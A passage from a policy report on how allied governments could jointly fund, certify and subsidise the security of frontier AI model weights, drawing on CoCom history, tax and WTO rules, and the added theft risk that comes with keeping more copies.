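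In the 1980s Congress added a reward for countries outside CoCom that adopted comparable controls. They could get the same easier access to American technology as members. Several neutral countries, including Switzerland and Finland, tightened their controls and received it. This is good evidence that offering access can change what governments do, at least when the technology is hard to get elsewhere.

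CoCom's best-known failure shows how hard it was to check compliance. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines with control systems from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers. The exporters had falsely described the machines, and the sale became public only in 1987, after a whistleblower reported it. Congress then banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, and Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports.

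American officials said the sale had made Soviet submarines harder to detect, but the submarines were already getting quieter before it, so the size of the damage is disputed. It is also unclear how much CoCom as a whole held the Soviet Union back. Soviet computing stayed well behind the West's, but Soviet industry had many other weaknesses that could have contributed to the gap.

AI security would be harder to police than CoCom's export controls in one respect. CoCom tried to stop companies from selling multi-tonne machines, whereas a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place. An agreement among allies would therefore need inspections before anything went wrong. CoCom had few such inspections, and its members relied mostly on each other's customs officers and prosecutors.

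### Joint funding, certificates and matching tax relief

Instead of offering chips, allies could pay for security together. As with a consortium of developers, the money would be most effective if spent on research and shared services, such as a team that carries out mock attacks. Olson and Zeckhauser's cost-sharing rule applies, but the members would have to agree on how much each stood to lose from a theft, and every government has a reason to give a low figure. A formula based on national income would be less accurate but much harder to manipulate.

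A joint fund could also pay to secure the weakest sites first, which national tax credits cannot do. But taxpayers in richer countries would then pay for security at sites abroad, and their legislators might prefer to buy the same equipment for sites at home, even if it does less good there.

Mutual recognition of security certificates costs less than separate national inspections. A developer would pass one inspection, and every member government would accept the result when deciding on contracts, export licences or subsidies. Without mutual recognition, a developer with sites in five countries might have to pass five inspections, and five teams would learn how to get past its defences.

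Governments already do something similar for ordinary IT products. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries accept security certificates that a smaller number of them issue. Since 2014, recognition has mostly covered only low levels of assurance or narrowly defined tests for particular products. Members trust one another's laboratories to check for basic flaws but not to judge resistance to a skilled attacker, which is the main thing a certificate for SL4 or SL5 would have to establish.

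Cooperation on testing AI models has gone further. The United States and nine other governments share evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Just Security also describes a joint US-British assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that took days instead of months, and proposes making such assessments permanent. Testing what a model can do requires much less trust than letting a foreign inspector see where its weights are stored, so successful joint testing is only weak evidence that governments could agree on inspections.

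Allied governments could agree on a matching rate of tax relief, with each paying for security within its own borders. This would be a simple way to give developers a similar incentive at each site, but the experience of Maryland and other places that have subsidised security suggests that the same headline rate could be worth very different amounts once local tax rules apply. Allies would also need a rule for shared costs. Without one, a developer that spent $100 million on software for sites in two countries could claim a 25 per cent credit on the full amount in both, receiving $50 million instead of $25 million.

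The 15 per cent global minimum tax, which many US allies apply to large companies, creates another problem. Suppose a developer's subsidiary earns $100 million in a country with a 20 per cent tax rate and receives a $10 million security tax credit.

- If the credit is non-refundable, the subsidiary's tax falls from $20 million to $10 million, or 10 per cent of its profit. Under the original minimum tax rules it would then owe a further $5 million, and lose half the credit.
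- If the credit is refundable within four years, the rules count it as income. The subsidiary has paid $20 million on $110 million, or about 18 per cent, and owes nothing more.

The example leaves out some allowances, and governments have since agreed to treat certain credits for real spending more leniently. Even so, the example gives allies a reason to choose refundable credits.

### What governments have signed and what others propose

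Most of the ambitious ideas for allied AI security are proposals. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, judged in June 2026 that allied coordination on Chinese AI "remains limited and ad hoc" (CNAS, 2026).

The institute that described the two American programmes also wants tighter conditions on exports. Chips would report their location, data-centre operators would verify large customers' identities, and technical checks would show what the chips were being used for. These measures are meant to keep chips and computing power away from China. They would do much less to prevent theft of weights, because an approved customer could still run a stolen model on chips in an approved location.

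GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* proposes that the United States finance computing infrastructure abroad and use trade agreements to encourage reliance on American AI, while enforcing strong security standards. Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) calls for an allied set of AI technologies with compatible standards and shared institutions. The commission behind it included people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, companies that would sell many of those technologies.

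Congress has also discussed allies, but mostly in connection with other problems. The joint report that accompanied the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) is about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and the distillation that may have helped produce them. Its last group of recommendations, "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies", takes up about one page out of about fifty.

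The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists only domestic ones, such as building an American open-weight alternative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work. None of those would pay anyone to protect weights. An earlier investigation, summarised in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, recommended passing the MATCH Act, which would require the State and Commerce Departments to first seek matching restrictions from other governments, as they once did through CoCom.

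The November report gives an example of why allies might care. Its foreword, from the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, describes attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacks show that a capable model outside its developer's control can harm people in a country that had no part in building it, though they don't show that the model's abilities came from theft.

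| Arrangement | Status | What it covers on security |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 chip framework | US regulation that nobody enforced | Detailed conditions on weights, buildings and staff |
| American AI Exports Program | US executive order | Security measures in each package, at no stated level |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Signed by more than 20 governments | Reliable supply chains |
| International evaluation network | Ten governments take part | Shared methods for testing models |
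| November 2026 House report | Recommendations by two committee chairmen | Mainly Chinese models and distillation |
| America First Policy Institute | Think-tank proposal | Checks on the location and use of chips |
| GovAI | Think-tank proposal | Strong standards as a condition of US support |
| Atlantic Council | Think-tank proposal | Compatible standards and shared institutions |

No signed agreement appears to set a common minimum level of protection for model weights.

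### Subsidy races and trade rules

Allies compete for data centres, so a security subsidy can easily become a way to attract them. Suppose a developer will spend $1 billion securing a new site in one of two countries, and both offer a 25 per cent credit. If one raises its rate to 40 per cent and the other matches it, taxpayers pay $400 million instead of $250 million, and the developer may build the same site in the same place. Studies of large, research-intensive firms give little reason to expect much extra security from the higher rate.

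Allied governments could limit competition over subsidies by agreeing on a maximum rate and by paying only for the extra cost of security, not the whole building. Both rules need enforcement, and a government that wants the jobs can get around them by offering cheap land or electricity. A fixed payment for reaching a common standard would be easier to compare across countries.

The World Trade Organization's subsidy agreement prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting or on buying domestic goods. Governments can also challenge a subsidy that is limited to particular companies or industries if it harms their own producers. A credit for a handful of frontier developers would be limited in this way. But the agreement covers trade in goods, and selling access to a model usually counts as a service, so a challenge would be difficult.

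The greater risk is a rule that favours local suppliers. If a country subsidised only secure servers made at home, much as Maryland subsidised only local security companies, it would probably break the WTO's ban on domestic-content requirements. The rules may not stop a determined government, because it could invoke the WTO's exception for essential security interests and the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019. An ally whose server makers lost sales could still retaliate with tariffs.

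The European Union is stricter with its own members, which generally need the European Commission's approval before they give selected companies aid that could distort trade within the Union. In most cases, aid of up to €300,000 per company over three years is exempt. That would cover a review like the ones Britain pays for, but not an isolated data centre. EU treaties also let members protect essential security interests connected with arms production. Whether a commercial AI model qualifies is uncertain, so a European government would be wise to ask for approval early.

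### Independence and wider exposure

Some allies may not want American technology if it comes with the security conditions. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, who sees many more calls for "AI sovereignty" and expects much of the world to lean, at least slightly, towards Chinese open-weight models. Those models come with no inspections, and their weights don't need protecting because anyone can download them.

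American policy gives allies some reason to worry about relying on American models. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*, US authorities now use export controls to decide which models are open to the public, which are banned, and which are reserved for approved users. A country whose hospitals or tax office depend on an American model could lose access to it without having any say in the decision.

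One reply is to let allied governments earn the benefits by protecting any frontier model to SL3 or SL4, wherever it was developed. The America First Policy Institute instead suggests that the infrastructure in American export packages might have to run American models. That could help American companies, but it would make the security conditions look like a way to sell American models, so allies would have less reason to trust them.

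Sharing access also creates more places to steal from. If a developer keeps its weights at one site with a 2.7 per cent risk of theft and puts copies at equally secure sites in four allied countries, the chance of at least one copy being stolen rises to about 13 per cent, assuming independent attacks. Each new site adds staff who need vetting and a government that may want to inspect it.

A data centre that holds protected weights can also serve other customers. ByteDance, a Chinese company, has used a shared data centre in Malaysia with 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which is legal because US export controls on the chips do not cover remote use. The January 2025 framework would have required dedicated devices for protected weights, which would have kept such customers off those machines but still allowed them to use others in the same data centre.

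The developer can avoid most of this exposure by keeping the weights in its home country and letting allies use the model remotely, which the framework also allowed. Allies would then have to send their data abroad and depend on a connection they don't control, so those most concerned about independence would like this option least. For them, fewer copies at very secure sites might be an acceptable compromise. A government that hosted a copy would have a direct interest in protecting it, especially if it knew it would lose the copy to another country after failing an inspection.
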